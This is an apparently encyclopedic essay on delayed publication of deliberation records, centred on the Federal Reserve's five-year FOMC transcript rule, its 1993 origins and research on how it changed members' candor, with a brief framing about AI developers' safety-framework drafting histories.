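# Delayed release of deliberation records: candor, accountability and AI safety decisions

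## What delayed release is and what it is supposed to do

Delayed release is the publication of a deliberation record after a period fixed in advance. A deliberation record captures what people said or wrote while making a decision, as distinct from the decision itself and the institution's official reasons for it. The lag between deliberation and publication varies widely. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve body that sets US interest rates, publishes transcripts about five years after it meets. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reports a lag of thirty years for the minutes of the European Central Bank's governing council.

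Leaks, inquiries and declassification also make old discussions public, but with delayed release the participants know the rule while they are talking. Any good or harm it does to the discussion comes from that knowledge, years before anyone reads the record.

In an invented example, a hospital's five-member equipment board must decide whether to keep using a model of infusion pump whose alarm has failed twice. Its one-line decision is to keep the pump in service. In a paragraph of official reasons, the board notes that the failures harmed nobody and that the manufacturer has supplied a software fix. The minutes, an edited summary without names, add that members discussed the cost of replacement, that one of them wanted to withdraw the pump, and that the vote was four to one. The transcript, a word-for-word or lightly edited record that names each speaker, gives a different impression of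 the meeting. The finance director says that no money remains for replacements. A ward doctor argues at length that nobody has tried the fix on the older pumps, then votes to keep them. When the chair asks who has read the engineer's report, two members admit that they have not.

The three shorter documents could all be accurate and still give a patient's family the wrong idea of why the pump stayed. Minutes are a borderline case, since someone has already chosen what to leave out. The argument about delay mostly concerns fuller records, such as transcripts, drafts and internal memos.

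AI developers produce the same kinds of documents. A safety framework is a published set of rules in which a frontier AI developer (a company building the most capable models) states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it requires if it finds them. The developer writes its own rules and can change them. A reader who compares two versions can see that a threshold has moved or a test has been removed, but not who objected or whether new evidence, the cost of the test or a rival's launch date led to the change. That information is in the drafting history, if anyone kept it.

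### The choices inside a rule

Two institutions can both practise delayed release and have little else in common, because the phrase leaves at least six things open.

- What goes into the record. A tape catches remarks that a note-taker would drop, and a rule about papers catches advice that nobody read aloud. Neither catches a pre-meeting, an unrecorded exchange in which members settle matters before the recorded meeting.
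- Whether speakers have names. Without names, outsiders can judge the committee but can only guess at the member.
- The lag, which can run by the calendar or from an event. In Sweden, according to Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. Working papers and internal recommendations come out only when voters can begin to judge the results.
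- Who may redact. Somebody has to take out personal data and trade secrets, and that person can take out embarrassments too. Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, observes of intelligence files that letting officials assess the harm of disclosure is "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence".
- Who holds the record in the meantime. US officials destroyed incriminating documents during the Iran-Contra affair, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. A retention duty, meaning a legal or contractual duty to keep a record, addresses this risk, and it can exist with or without a duty to publish.
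- Whether anyone can revoke the rule. President George W. Bush issued an order that allowed a sitting president to withhold the papers of past presidents. As Sagar recounts, archivists and historians pointed out that it came shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due to open.

### The case for waiting

If the record came out immediately, a member who raised a bad idea and dropped it an hour later would find it in the next day's news, along with a rival's comment. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress in 1993 that debate could not work if members feared that "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions would soon be made public". The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1974, when it recognised a president's privilege to withhold some internal discussion. It said that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern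 for appearances".

Greenspan's "soon" is compatible with release after a delay. Some of the harm from early publication comes from third parties who can use the information only while it is fresh, and a short delay may be enough to prevent that harm. Prat cites a US proposal to make mutual funds disclose their holdings more often, usually after a sixty-day delay. Its drafters judged this long enough to stop other traders from copying the funds or trading ahead of them. Embarrassment lasts longer than a trading position, so a delay that protects speakers has to be longer.

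Citizens cannot hold officials to account without knowing what the officials are doing and why, according to an essay on the Blog of the APA (2026), the American Philosophical Association's site. A member who is certain that the record will never be released can arrive unprepared, or argue for a former employer's interest, without risking his or her reputation.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this bind in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Sagar quotes him as saying that the conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself", because accountability requires publicity but a democratic government can have a legitimate need for secrecy. Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already proposed a test for when secrecy is acceptable. The government may hide the details of a policy, but it must disclose the policy itself and the fact that it is withholding something. Citizens can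 decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and review the details once it is in force. A delayed-release rule fits this test fairly well if the institution announces that the record exists and when it will be opened.

The argument for later review is much older. Jeremy Bentham held that the harm done by publicity eventually ends, whereas "at no time can the good produced by publicity cease to exist or operate". If he was right, every secret has a date after which releasing it does only good. But Bentham made exceptions for defence and foreign relations, where he saw no natural limit to the need for secrecy. Sagar builds on these exceptions, arguing that if nobody can predict when an intelligence file will become harmless, somebody must judge, and the judge will usually be the government whose conduct is in question. He grants that other kinds of policy secrecy are better suited to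 later scrutiny. An argument about interest rates, for example, becomes less sensitive on a roughly predictable schedule.

One alternative to delayed release is the proposal in the book *Secret Government* that legislators deliberate behind closed doors, with outside accountability mechanisms and a special way of choosing who takes part.

The case for delayed release rests partly on the premise that people say what they really think when no outsider is listening. That premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In *Open-Secret Voting*, Vermeule (2010) collected examples of bodies that gave different answers in public and in secret. In 1964 the congress of the Universal Postal Union voted openly, 58 to 30, to exclude South Africa over apartheid, and then voted 58 to 56 against exclusion by secret ballot. All seven members of an Alaskan council that selected judges spoke in favour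 of one candidate, who then lost the secret ballot four to three. Bentham would have taken the secret vote as the real one. John Stuart Mill's view that openness makes voters answerable to their fellow citizens is a reason to prefer the open vote. Vermeule argues that we cannot tell from the discrepancy alone which of them is right, and the same caution applies to a committee that talks differently once it knows that a transcript will come out.

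### Career concerns

After five years, a discussion no longer contains information that could move markets, but the speaker's reputation is still at stake. Economists use the term "career concerns" for a decision-maker's interest in what outsiders will conclude about his or her ability. Hansen and colleagues suggest that for FOMC members, the reward for a good reputation may be a better job later or simply the pleasure of being an acknowledged expert.

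Career concerns can improve a discussion because people prepare better when they know that their contribution will be seen. This is called the discipline effect. The standard account is Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which models a manager whose talent is unknown to everyone, including the manager. Each period the market observes output, which is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and revises its estimate of talent. Extra effort would raise that estimate, so the manager works. Holmström compares this to a rat race, because the market expects the effort and subtracts it from output, so a manager who slacked would look less talented than he or she is.

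The strength of the incentive depends on how far one new observation moves the market's estimate. Call the precision of the existing estimate *h* and the precision of a single observation *e* (precision is the inverse of variance, so less luck means a higher *e*). The new observation gets a weight of *e*/(*h* + *e*). With both at 1, a newcomer's first observation counts for half of the revised estimate. After nine observations, *h* has risen to 10, and the next one counts for an eleventh. Discipline should therefore be strongest among newcomers. It should also be stronger when outsiders can see individual performance more clearly, as they can with a transcript that includes names. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected errors in Holmström's mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

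The conformity effect works against this. People who know that their contributions will be seen are reluctant to disagree or speculate. Prat derives the effect by distinguishing between outsiders seeing an expert's choice and seeing its consequences. The following example uses his numbers but replaces his setting with a bank examination. A bank is equally likely to be failing or sound, and its examiner is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad examiner's reading is random. A good examiner always recognises a failing bank but is right only half the time about a sound one.

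A reading of "failing" is therefore a sign of talent, since three-fifths of the examiners who get it are good, against one-third of those who get "sound". If outsiders see only whether the examiner's call turned out right, the examiner does best by reporting the reading honestly, and the call is right five times in eight. If outsiders also see the call itself, examiners stop reporting honestly. When the bank is failing, saying "failing" looks clever and saying "sound" proves that the examiner is bad. When the bank is sound, neither call reveals anything about talent. Since "failing" is never the worse call for an examiner's reputation, every examiner makes it. The call is then right half the time, and outsiders learn nothing about who is good.

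Conformity of this kind is not inevitable. Prat shows that examiners still report honestly when outsiders see their judgments, provided that good examiners wrongly flag a sound bank no more than a quarter of the time. Conformity arises when one opinion is much better evidence of talent than the other. Reports can also be distorted away from the consensus. Hansen and colleagues review models in which experts who know their own ability take contrary positions to look clever.

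Theory cannot settle which effect is larger, because each model leaves out what the other studies. Holmström models a manager who chooses how hard to work but has no private opinion to suppress, while Prat models an expert who has an opinion but does not choose how hard to work. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, a paper on committees, makes the same point about the two branches of the literature. Combining the two effects would require knowing how much a committee's decisions depend on members' preparation and how much on their willingness to voice unpopular views, which varies by committee.

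Neither model includes a delay, but a rough extension of them suggests a problem for advocates of delay. Members would rather avoid effort, so a distant reward motivates less of it. If each year of delay reduces a reward's value to a member by a tenth, a reward five years away is worth 59 percent of the same reward today. In Prat's example, the expert gives up nothing by conforming, so even a heavily discounted reputation is reason enough to conform. On these assumptions, delay would weaken the discipline effect and leave the conformity effect unchanged. For delay to work as its advocates hope, members must also care enough about getting the decision right to outweigh their distant concern for reputation.

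A lag can also help by letting the results come in before the record opens. In Prat's model, only the fear of visible failure deters conformity, and the more clearly outsiders can see the consequences of a choice, the more of the choice itself they can safely see. He concludes that institutions should not reveal an action before its consequences are known, which is roughly the Swedish practice. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the bank examiner conformed even though everyone eventually learned whether the bank was sound. *Costly transparency* (2012) reaches a harsher result, that when people already hold a strong enough belief about the true state of affairs, it is never best for them to observe both the expert's choice and its consequences, and a transcript that opens after the event shows them both.

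Prat's analysis also explains why the promise has to be binding in advance. Once the expert has acted, outsiders always gain by looking, and they gain most when the promise not to look did most to keep the expert honest. If committee members suspect that their successors will open the files early, they will behave as if the files were already open.

### How delay can fail

People may censor themselves even when release is delayed. If the delay is five years, a member who is fifty today can expect to be in the job market, or at least in the news, when the transcript appears. That member can read out a prepared text, or settle the real question by phone the night before. Sagar notes that officials in the Clinton administration wrote in code to avoid incriminating themselves. The resulting record is misleading, which may be worse than having none, since historians will trust it.

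Even a candid record may be released too late for some purposes. Bentham was right that publicity never stops being useful, but it becomes less useful for holding people responsible or changing a policy. By the time the file opens, those people may have retired and the policy may be impossible to reverse. Sagar cites Tocqueville's remark that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late, and concludes that citizens need to hear of abuses early enough to prevent the harm.

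A shorter lag makes the second failure less likely and the first more likely. In theory, there may be no lag at which both are tolerable. Most of the evidence doesn't help identify one, because it compares people who expected eventual release with people who believed their words would stay secret permanently. If a study finds that transcripts changed a committee's meetings, we still can't tell whether a ten-year lag would have changed them less than a five-year one.

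## The Federal Reserve's five-year rule

The Federal Reserve settled on a five-year lag mainly for legal reasons. In late 1993 it had to decide how long it could keep old FOMC transcripts closed. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, and others believed five years was the longest period the Justice Department would defend if someone requested the transcripts under the Freedom of Information Act. Several members thought three years would be enough. The aim seems to have been to keep the transcripts closed for as long as possible, according to *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

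### The memorandum and the tapes

From 1936 the committee kept detailed minutes for its own use, written in the third person and often attributing views to named members. Congressman Wright Patman, a persistent critic of the Fed, wanted to read them. In 1961 the Fed gave the 1960 minutes to a congressional committee that he chaired, on condition that they stay private, but a digest of them leaked. Three years later the Fed refused to give him the next batch but deposited all the minutes from before 1961 in the National Archives. Releasing minutes after about five years became the custom.

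The Freedom of Information Act, which took effect in 1967, threatened that custom, so the committee split its minutes in two. A short document listing attendance and decisions would satisfy the Act. The rest went into a Memorandum of Discussion, a narrative that could run to 100 pages and stayed closed for five years.

In 1975 David Merrill, a law student, sued for the latest records, and two courts held that the Fed must release factual material sooner. A subcommittee proposed removing the deliberations from the memorandum. Arthur Burns, then chairman, worried that this version made the committee look as if it did little except review data, and that a memorandum in any form would attract more lawsuits. In May 1976 the committee stopped producing the memorandum. The public summary that replaced it relied on phrases such as "a number of members felt". The summary of the January 1977 meeting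 was 31 pages long, while the memorandum from a year earlier was 123. The Supreme Court later set aside the ruling for Merrill, and in 1981 the Fed won the case. By then it had gone five years without its best record, which it had given up to escape the lawsuit.

Burns doubted that the memorandum was gone for good. Staff were already taping meetings and typing rough transcripts to help them write the minutes, and he told them to keep the transcripts in case they had to reconstruct memoranda for past meetings. Staff continued to record over the tapes. Stephen Axilrod, the Fed's senior monetary policy staffer until 1986, later said he had tried to get someone to approve destroying the transcripts, but nobody would after the scandal over President Nixon's secret recordings. By 1993, seventeen years of transcripts were in four locked file drawers near the chairman's office.

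Many of the people whose words were in the stored transcripts thought that no transcripts had survived. Edward Boehne, who attended meetings as a staff member in the mid-1970s and later became president of the Philadelphia Fed, had understood that there were none.

### The discovery in 1993

Henry Gonzalez, the Texas congressman who chaired the House Banking Committee, wanted the FOMC to publish its minutes within a week and videotapes of its meetings after two months. In the autumn of 1993 he called all the FOMC's members to testify. On a conference call on 5 October to prepare, Greenspan mentioned that raw material for old memoranda still existed, but his colleagues missed or misunderstood the point.

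On a second call on 15 October, he told them plainly that the Fed had unedited transcripts going back more than ten years. Some governors had probably known for a long time, but at least some of the regional bank presidents were hearing of them for the first time. Silas Keehn of the Chicago Fed realised he would have to rewrite his testimony. Boehne complained that the rules "are different from what people have proceeded on". Greenspan said he had learned of the transcripts only a year earlier and assumed that everyone else knew.

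Greenspan told Congress that year that early publication would inhibit debate, and he warned that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He was opposing Gonzalez's proposals for release within weeks or months.

Greenspan disclosed the transcripts at the hearing on 19 October, and the press barely noticed. A week later Gonzalez accused the Fed of "a code of silence", and the story reached front pages across the country. The Fed looked into writing new memoranda from the transcripts and destroying the originals. But the Federal Records Act covered the transcripts, and the National Archives had serious reservations about destroying them. The Attorney General had just told agencies to presume in favour of disclosure, and Gonzalez's committee could in any case subpoena the files and publish them itself.

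On 16 November the FOMC agreed to release transcripts more than five years old. Governor Lawrence Lindsey objected to changing the rules after people had spoken. His first choice was never to release them, followed by waiting thirty years, then twenty-nine. "My 26th choice would be five years," he said. His objection was fair, since those speakers had never agreed to delayed release. But because they wrongly believed their words would stay secret, the old transcripts are valuable to researchers as a baseline for the later ones.

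The committee found it harder to decide what to publish about future meetings. Members split evenly among transcripts, a revived memorandum and fuller minutes. Greenspan suggested a memorandum with a three-year lag, shorter than the lag for the old transcripts because participants would know in advance that their positions would be published. He then asked the committee whether to stop taping, and said it was "the wrong time to turn off the tape". Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed thought that stopping would make the committee look less open just as it was trying to become more open. The committee postponed the decision and kept recording.

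The Fed released the first old transcripts, about 350 pages from the second half of 1988, in March 1994. In early February 1995 the FOMC formally adopted a rule that transcripts of future meetings would be published after five years. Alan Blinder, the vice chairman, presented the policy as the accountability that the Fed owed in return for its independence. The Fed also had a more immediate reason to act, because congressional staff had told it that legislation was likely if it did not set a rule itself. Since the committee made the policy, it can change it without an act of Congress.

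Gonzalez had alleged that the call of 15 October was a conspiracy to mislead Congress, and the Fed had let congressional staff listen to the recording. Gonzalez did not change his mind, but Boehne had by then come to think the tape had been very useful in showing that there was no conspiracy.

### How the rule works

The Fed publishes a full calendar year of transcripts at a time and has no fixed release date. It released the 2010 transcripts in January 2016, so the public waited six years for the transcript of that year's first meeting and just over five for the last. The 2009 transcripts did not appear until March 2015.

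Staff produce each transcript from an audio recording soon after the meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*. They lightly edit the speakers' words for clarity where necessary, and participants have several weeks to check the text for accuracy. Past and present members had no chance to check the edited transcripts from before 1994, which still contain errors. The Fed can delete confidential information from or about foreign officials, businesses and identifiable people. It describes the amount deleted as very small, and a gap in the text marks each deletion.

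The Fed publishes some of the same information sooner than the transcripts. The committee issues a statement after each meeting and, three weeks after the decision, publishes minutes that summarise the discussion and give its reasons. Before December 2004 the minutes came out only after the following meeting. Four times a year the committee also publishes a summary of participants' economic forecasts. The Fed releases the individual forecasts after five years, but it waits ten years to name who made those from between 2007 and 2015. It releases the detailed forecasts that staff prepare for the committee after five years, as it does the transcripts.

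The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* (2017) says the five-year delay is meant to help participants exchange views candidly. At the time, the Bank of Japan waited ten years to release the same kind of record.

### What outsiders lose by waiting

Investors try to predict interest rates without knowing what policymakers said to each other at their last meeting. In the New York Fed staff report *Fed Transparency and Policy Expectation Errors*, Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues (2023) estimated how much better those predictions could have been if the Fed had released the transcripts and staff forecasts immediately.

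The researchers began with the price of federal funds futures, contracts that pay according to where the Fed's policy rate ends up, on the day after each meeting. This price is a fair guide to what investors expected based on public information. The researchers then built a model that combined the price with the confidential material from the same meeting. To turn the transcripts into numbers, they had New York Fed analysts label about 2,350 sentences by topic and tone, with three people reading each one. Language models trained on those labels then classified the rest of the text. For instance, a sentence about worsening market liquidity would count as negative in tone and its topic as financial stability.

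Between 1996 and 2016, the model beat the futures market at predicting rates three, six and nine months ahead. The whole advantage came from periods when the Fed was cutting rates, and the extra material didn't help while the Fed was raising rates or holding them near zero. Around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, the model predicted six-month cuts up to 1.25 percentage points larger than futures prices implied. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, was 40 to 50 percent lower, so its typical miss was about a quarter smaller.

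Fischer and colleagues tested whether investors could have learned the same things a few weeks later from minutes and speeches. They gave the model only the confidential material from the previous meeting, since prices should by then have reflected the minutes and speeches about that meeting. The model still did better than the market during rate cuts, though by a smaller margin. The minutes would also have led readers to expect a more cheerful discussion than the one in the transcript.

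The staff forecasts added little. In 2007 and 2008 the most useful information included how often members talked about financial stability and how worried they sounded. When the researchers gave the model the following month's economic data, to imitate a Fed that could see ahead, the text measures kept at least three-quarters of their predictive power. They conclude that investors mainly lacked knowledge of how officials would react to bad news. Officials may find their reactions hard to explain in advance, because severe downturns are rare and each calls for a different response.

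The 1.25-point gap is the widest in two episodes of rate cuts, so it overstates the usual loss. The calculation also assumes that members would have said the same things if they had expected publication the next day, which Greenspan denied. The result is a better measure of what the existing transcripts contain than of what immediate release would achieve. It is also of little use for judging shorter lags. A transcript published after one year would still arrive too late for a nine-month forecast, though investors might learn sooner how the committee tends to react.

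### Kevin Warsh's old record and new rules

Kevin Warsh was a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011 and returned as chairman in May 2026. He avoids signalling where interest rates are going, so in August 2026 three Wall Street Journal reporters reviewed his forecasts and transcripts from 2007 to 2011. Their article describes how he disagreed with his colleagues about the aftermath of the financial crisis. Most of them thought that 9 percent unemployment would hold prices down. Warsh believed that the crisis and unfriendly government policy had done lasting damage to the labour market, which left less slack than that rate would normally mean.

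Unemployment later fell to 3.5 percent, far below what he had thought likely, and inflation was lower than officials expected for most of the following decade. Many on Wall Street had read his old record as proof that he was tough on inflation. The reporters suggest instead that he has an unusual theory of what causes it. That theory could affect what he does now, because he has suggested that artificial intelligence could give the economy more room to grow. The Fed released the record too late for anyone to question him about it while he was a governor, but it became useful again when he returned with more power.

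Warsh would like to publish less of this material. In a 2023 interview for a forthcoming book, he said that policymakers who know they are being taped "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight" and so hedge. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) reports that he favoured recording and publishing only a final round in which members explain their votes, as he had recommended to the Bank of England in 2014. If the Fed had worked that way in his first term, the reporters would have had his forecasts and his reasons for voting, but not the earlier argument. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed and politics, told Reuters that suspicions would grow once people learned that the Fed was turning off the recorder. Greenspan and Stern had shied away from the same step in 1993.

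Warsh has already cut back other communications. The statement after his first meeting, in June 2026, had 132 words, compared with 341 in April, by the Associated Press's count, and it gave no hint of future moves. He submitted no forecast of his own. He has kept the press conferences, and in July he committed to holding them at least through the end of the year, according to Kitco News' *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee* (2026).

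The transcript rule is under review. At his June press conference, Chairman Warsh listed transcripts and minutes among the subjects of a communications review that he expected to finish by year-end (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). Peter Fisher, a business school professor, and two former central bank heads, Arminio Fraga of Brazil and Mervyn King of England, lead the review's task force (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). As of mid-November 2026, the task force does not appear to have reported, and the five-year rule appears to be unchanged.

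The Fed has created a type of meeting that will be almost entirely deliberation. One of its eight meetings in 2027 will deal only with broad strategy, with no vote on interest rates and no policy statement expected, and Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). The first will be in October 2027, as Central Banking's *Fed designates October 2027 for its first ‘strategy-only’ meeting* (2026) reports. When journalists asked what the Fed would disclose afterwards, Warsh said "it's not obvious", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go*.

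## What changed in Federal Reserve meetings after 1993

Researchers can compare FOMC transcripts from before November 1993, when most members expected permanent secrecy, with transcripts from later meetings, when members expected release after five years.

Economists call this a natural experiment, meaning an event that puts people in different conditions for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The FOMC acted under pressure from Congress, and most members were surprised to learn that the old transcripts existed. If the committee had volunteered to publish its discussions, it may already have been changing the way it talked, which would make the effect of publication hard to isolate. Hansen and colleagues identify four members who had found out about the transcripts earlier in 1993. If those four had already become more guarded, a before-and-after comparison would understate the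 change. The estimated effects tended to grow when the researchers left them out.

A bigger problem is that the experiment happened only once, so the effects of the new rule are mixed with those of anything else that changed around the same time. President Clinton was appointing governors with more academic backgrounds. The economist John Taylor published an influential formula for setting interest rates in 1993, which may have made discussions more technical at every central bank. The committee also discusses different topics in recessions than in recoveries. The studies differ mainly in how they try to separate the effects of the new rule from these other influences.

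### Disagreement with the chair

Formal votes show little of the disagreement among members, because members rarely vote against the decision. Tsang and Yang (2024), in *Agree to Disagree*, counted only 6.93 percent of votes between 1976 and 2018 as dissents. Members often vote for a policy they have just argued against. In May 1998 Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, called for tighter policy because she was worried about inflation, then voted to leave rates alone. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members at many meetings propose two, three or more different decisions. Researchers therefore read the transcripts for voiced dissent, meaning disagreement a member expresses in the discussion, however he or she votes.

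Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first to use the events of 1993 in this way, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. They studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, all chaired by Alan Greenspan. Meade had read the policy discussions and recorded whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposal, wanted a lower interest rate or wanted a higher one. Members were less likely to voice dissent after 1993. In the working paper of the same name, Meade and Stasavage (2004) found this for both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's stated leaning about its next move.

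The political scientists Gardner and Woolley describe the fall as small, from a level that was already low. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses a longer series of 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Over that period, 22 percent of voiced recommendations differed from the final decision, compared with 7 percent of votes. The paper counts a member as disagreeing with the chair if their preferred rates differed by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before the change, the governors in Washington disagreed with the chair 29 percent of the time. Allowing for economic conditions, that rate then fell by about ten percentage points, and the rate for the regional bank presidents fell by about four.

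A fall in dissent doesn't prove that anyone became timid. Gardner and Woolley point out that new members were more moderate than those they replaced, and that Greenspan may have worked harder for agreement. Dissent would also disappear from the transcripts if members had moved their arguments to pre-meetings.

### Longer speeches and fewer questions

To account for turnover, Hansen and colleagues followed only the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. They compared each member with his or her own earlier average. They also analyzed two parts of the meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members take turns describing the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the policy discussion, the chairman proposes an interest rate and the others respond, so they can write less in advance.

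The table gives their main results per member and per meeting, as percentages of the average before November 1993. The two right-hand columns compare members whose experience working for the Fed differs by twenty years. A plus sign means the newcomer's figure rose more, or fell less, than the veteran's.

| Measure | Economic discussion, average change | Policy discussion, average change | Economic discussion, newcomers against veterans | Policy discussion, newcomers against veterans |
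|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% | not significant | not significant |
| Statements | not significant | −15.7% | not significant | −33.7% |
| Questions | not significant | −29.4% | not significant | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% | +48.1% | +77.8% |
| Predicted chance of no dissent | not measured | not significant | not measured | +3.5% |

Before the change, the average member spoke about six times in the policy discussion. Afterwards, members spoke about once less per meeting but used nearly a third more words overall, which implies that the typical statement grew from roughly 50 words to roughly 75. The average number of questions per member fell from about 1.4 to about one. Hansen and colleagues conclude that members were reading from scripts more and debating less.

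Members cited more numbers partly because their speeches were longer. In the policy discussion, words rose by 30 percent and numbers by 45 percent, so numbers per word rose by only about a tenth. In the economic discussion, numbers per word rose by about 40 percent, which is better evidence that members were bringing more data to the meeting. But the share of time members spent on topics about data did not change significantly on average in either discussion.

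After 1993 staff also began lightly editing speakers' words in the transcripts. If an editor removes a brief interruption or half a question, the transcript will contain fewer statements and questions even if the conversation was just as lively. Such editing would shorten the text, so it can't explain the rise in the number of words, which is therefore a more reliable finding than the fall in questions.

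To estimate dissent, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It sorted the words used in the meetings into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade, and estimated the percentage of each member's remarks that belonged to each topic. Using Meade's readings, the researchers identified which topics came up when members disagreed with Greenspan. They could then use any member's topics to predict the chance that the member was not dissenting. That chance should have risen if transparency had made the whole committee more deferential, but it was 1.3 percent lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

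This is hard to reconcile with the fall in dissent that Meade and Stasavage found, since the two studies cover nearly the same meetings and one uses the other's data on dissent. One possible explanation is that some of the fall came from the arrival of more moderate members, whom Hansen and colleagues left out. Another is that topics are a poor guide to disagreement, since two members can both spend five minutes on inflation and draw opposite conclusions about interest rates.

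### Newcomers and veterans

Comparing averages before and after the new rule can't separate its effect from that of other events in the mid-1990s. Hansen and colleagues therefore looked for a difference that career concerns would produce but the business cycle would not. Career concerns should be strongest among newcomers, so newcomers should have reacted more than veterans to knowing that outsiders would later read their words.

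The researchers assumed that a member's behaviour at a meeting was the sum of several parts:

*behaviour* = the member's usual level + the level for that meeting + an effect of experience + *φ* × *experience* (after 1993 only) + noise

The level for each meeting accounts for anything that affected everyone present, such as a recession, a new fashion in economics or a change in how staff edited the transcripts. The key number, *φ*, measures how much the effect of one more year of experience changed after 1993. For the count of numbers cited in the economic discussion, *φ* was −0.21, so a newcomer's count rose by about four more than that of a colleague with twenty more years at the Fed. That difference is roughly half of the earlier average count.

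In the economic discussion, newcomers also covered a wider range of policy topics than veterans, and their choice of topics moved away from the committee's average. This looks like the discipline effect, since people who had prepared more would have more to raise. In the policy discussion, newcomers spoke less often, asked far fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. They also became more likely than veterans to sound as if they agreed with Greenspan, which suggests the conformity effect. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had said years earlier that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors.

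If newcomers became more agreeable relative to veterans while the average level of agreement stayed the same, the simplest interpretation is that veterans became slightly more willing to disagree. A rule can therefore make some members more cautious without making the committee as a whole more cautious. But if the newest members stop voicing their doubts, the committee may lose the views that its veterans are least likely to offer.

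The evidence for conformity is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers replaced their predicted measure of dissent with Meade and Stasavage's direct readings, newcomers still appeared to dissent less, but the result was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics, the number that fitted the transcripts best, although the size of the effect was similar. The falls in newcomers' statements and questions don't depend on the topic model, so they are better evidence that newcomers withdrew from the argument, but newcomers could have withdrawn without agreeing with their colleagues.

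The evidence for discipline also has a weak point. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation on meetings from before the real change, pretending that the rule had changed in October 1990. They should have found no effect, and almost none of the results were significant. But the gap between newcomers and veterans in numbers cited during the economic discussion was 47.5 percent, almost exactly the same as after the real change. The estimate was so imprecise that Hansen and colleagues regard it as noise. They may be right, but the result for the policy discussion is easier to trust, because the gap there ran in the opposite direction in the false test.

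The main results mostly held up under the other checks. Greenspan used to visit governors privately before meetings, so a study of the formal discussion might miss what they had already settled with him. Leaving out all the governors except Greenspan made the main results stronger. Kevin Warsh argued in 2014 that inexperience would matter only in a member's first six months. Dropping each member's earliest meetings weakened the effects somewhat, but they largely remained.

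### Whether discipline outweighed conformity

Better preparation increases how much a committee learns from its members, while greater reluctance to speak up reduces it. To compare these effects, Hansen and colleagues asked whether newcomers had more influence on their colleagues after 1993. They reasoned that if a member says something informative, others will start talking about the same things.

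They first measured how closely each member's topics in the economic discussion resembled each colleague's topics in the later policy discussion. They then turned these comparisons into a score using a method related to PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages. A member scores highly if other influential members take up his or her topics, much as a web page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. They also compared each meeting's policy discussion with the next meeting's. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, had written that arguments often took until the next meeting to work, with seeds "sown at one meeting and harvested at the next".

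Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Measured from one meeting to the next, the gain was 0.8 to 5.5 percent for influence on the whole committee and 1.6 to 12.4 percent for influence on Greenspan, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The evidence that newcomers gained influence on Greenspan within a single meeting was weak. When the researchers used the false date of October 1990, they found no significant results. They conclude that the gain from extra preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

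That conclusion depends on treating similarity as influence. If a newcomer raises the housing market in July and Greenspan discusses it in August, the newcomer may have persuaded him that it was important, or may have correctly guessed what he was going to care about. A cautious member who wants to fit in has good reason to make such guesses, so successful conformity could also raise the score, even though the calculation removes whatever the whole committee was talking about at the time.

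The influence score also does not measure whether the committee made better decisions, as Hansen and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that transparency changed the information available to policymakers. I would be more cautious and say that newcomers prepared more and took less part in the exchange, and that the influence score is suggestive evidence about whether the extra preparation or the reduced participation mattered more.

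### Reasoning and vocabulary

Greenspan had predicted that members would stop reasoning with each other if they expected publication. In 2017 Gardner and Woolley tested this on every transcript from 1978 to 2007. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases people use when they give reasons or weigh evidence, and counted the sentences that contained at least one. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3 percent before the change to 18.6 percent after it.

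The increase began almost exactly when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, six years before anyone expected publication, so it is not good evidence that publication improved the discussion. After the researchers controlled for who was chairman, economic conditions, members' length of service and the amount of disagreement, they found no significant effect of the new rule in either direction. Members used fewer contractions such as "I'm" and "you've" immediately after the change, as people do when they speak more formally, but most of that effect soon faded.

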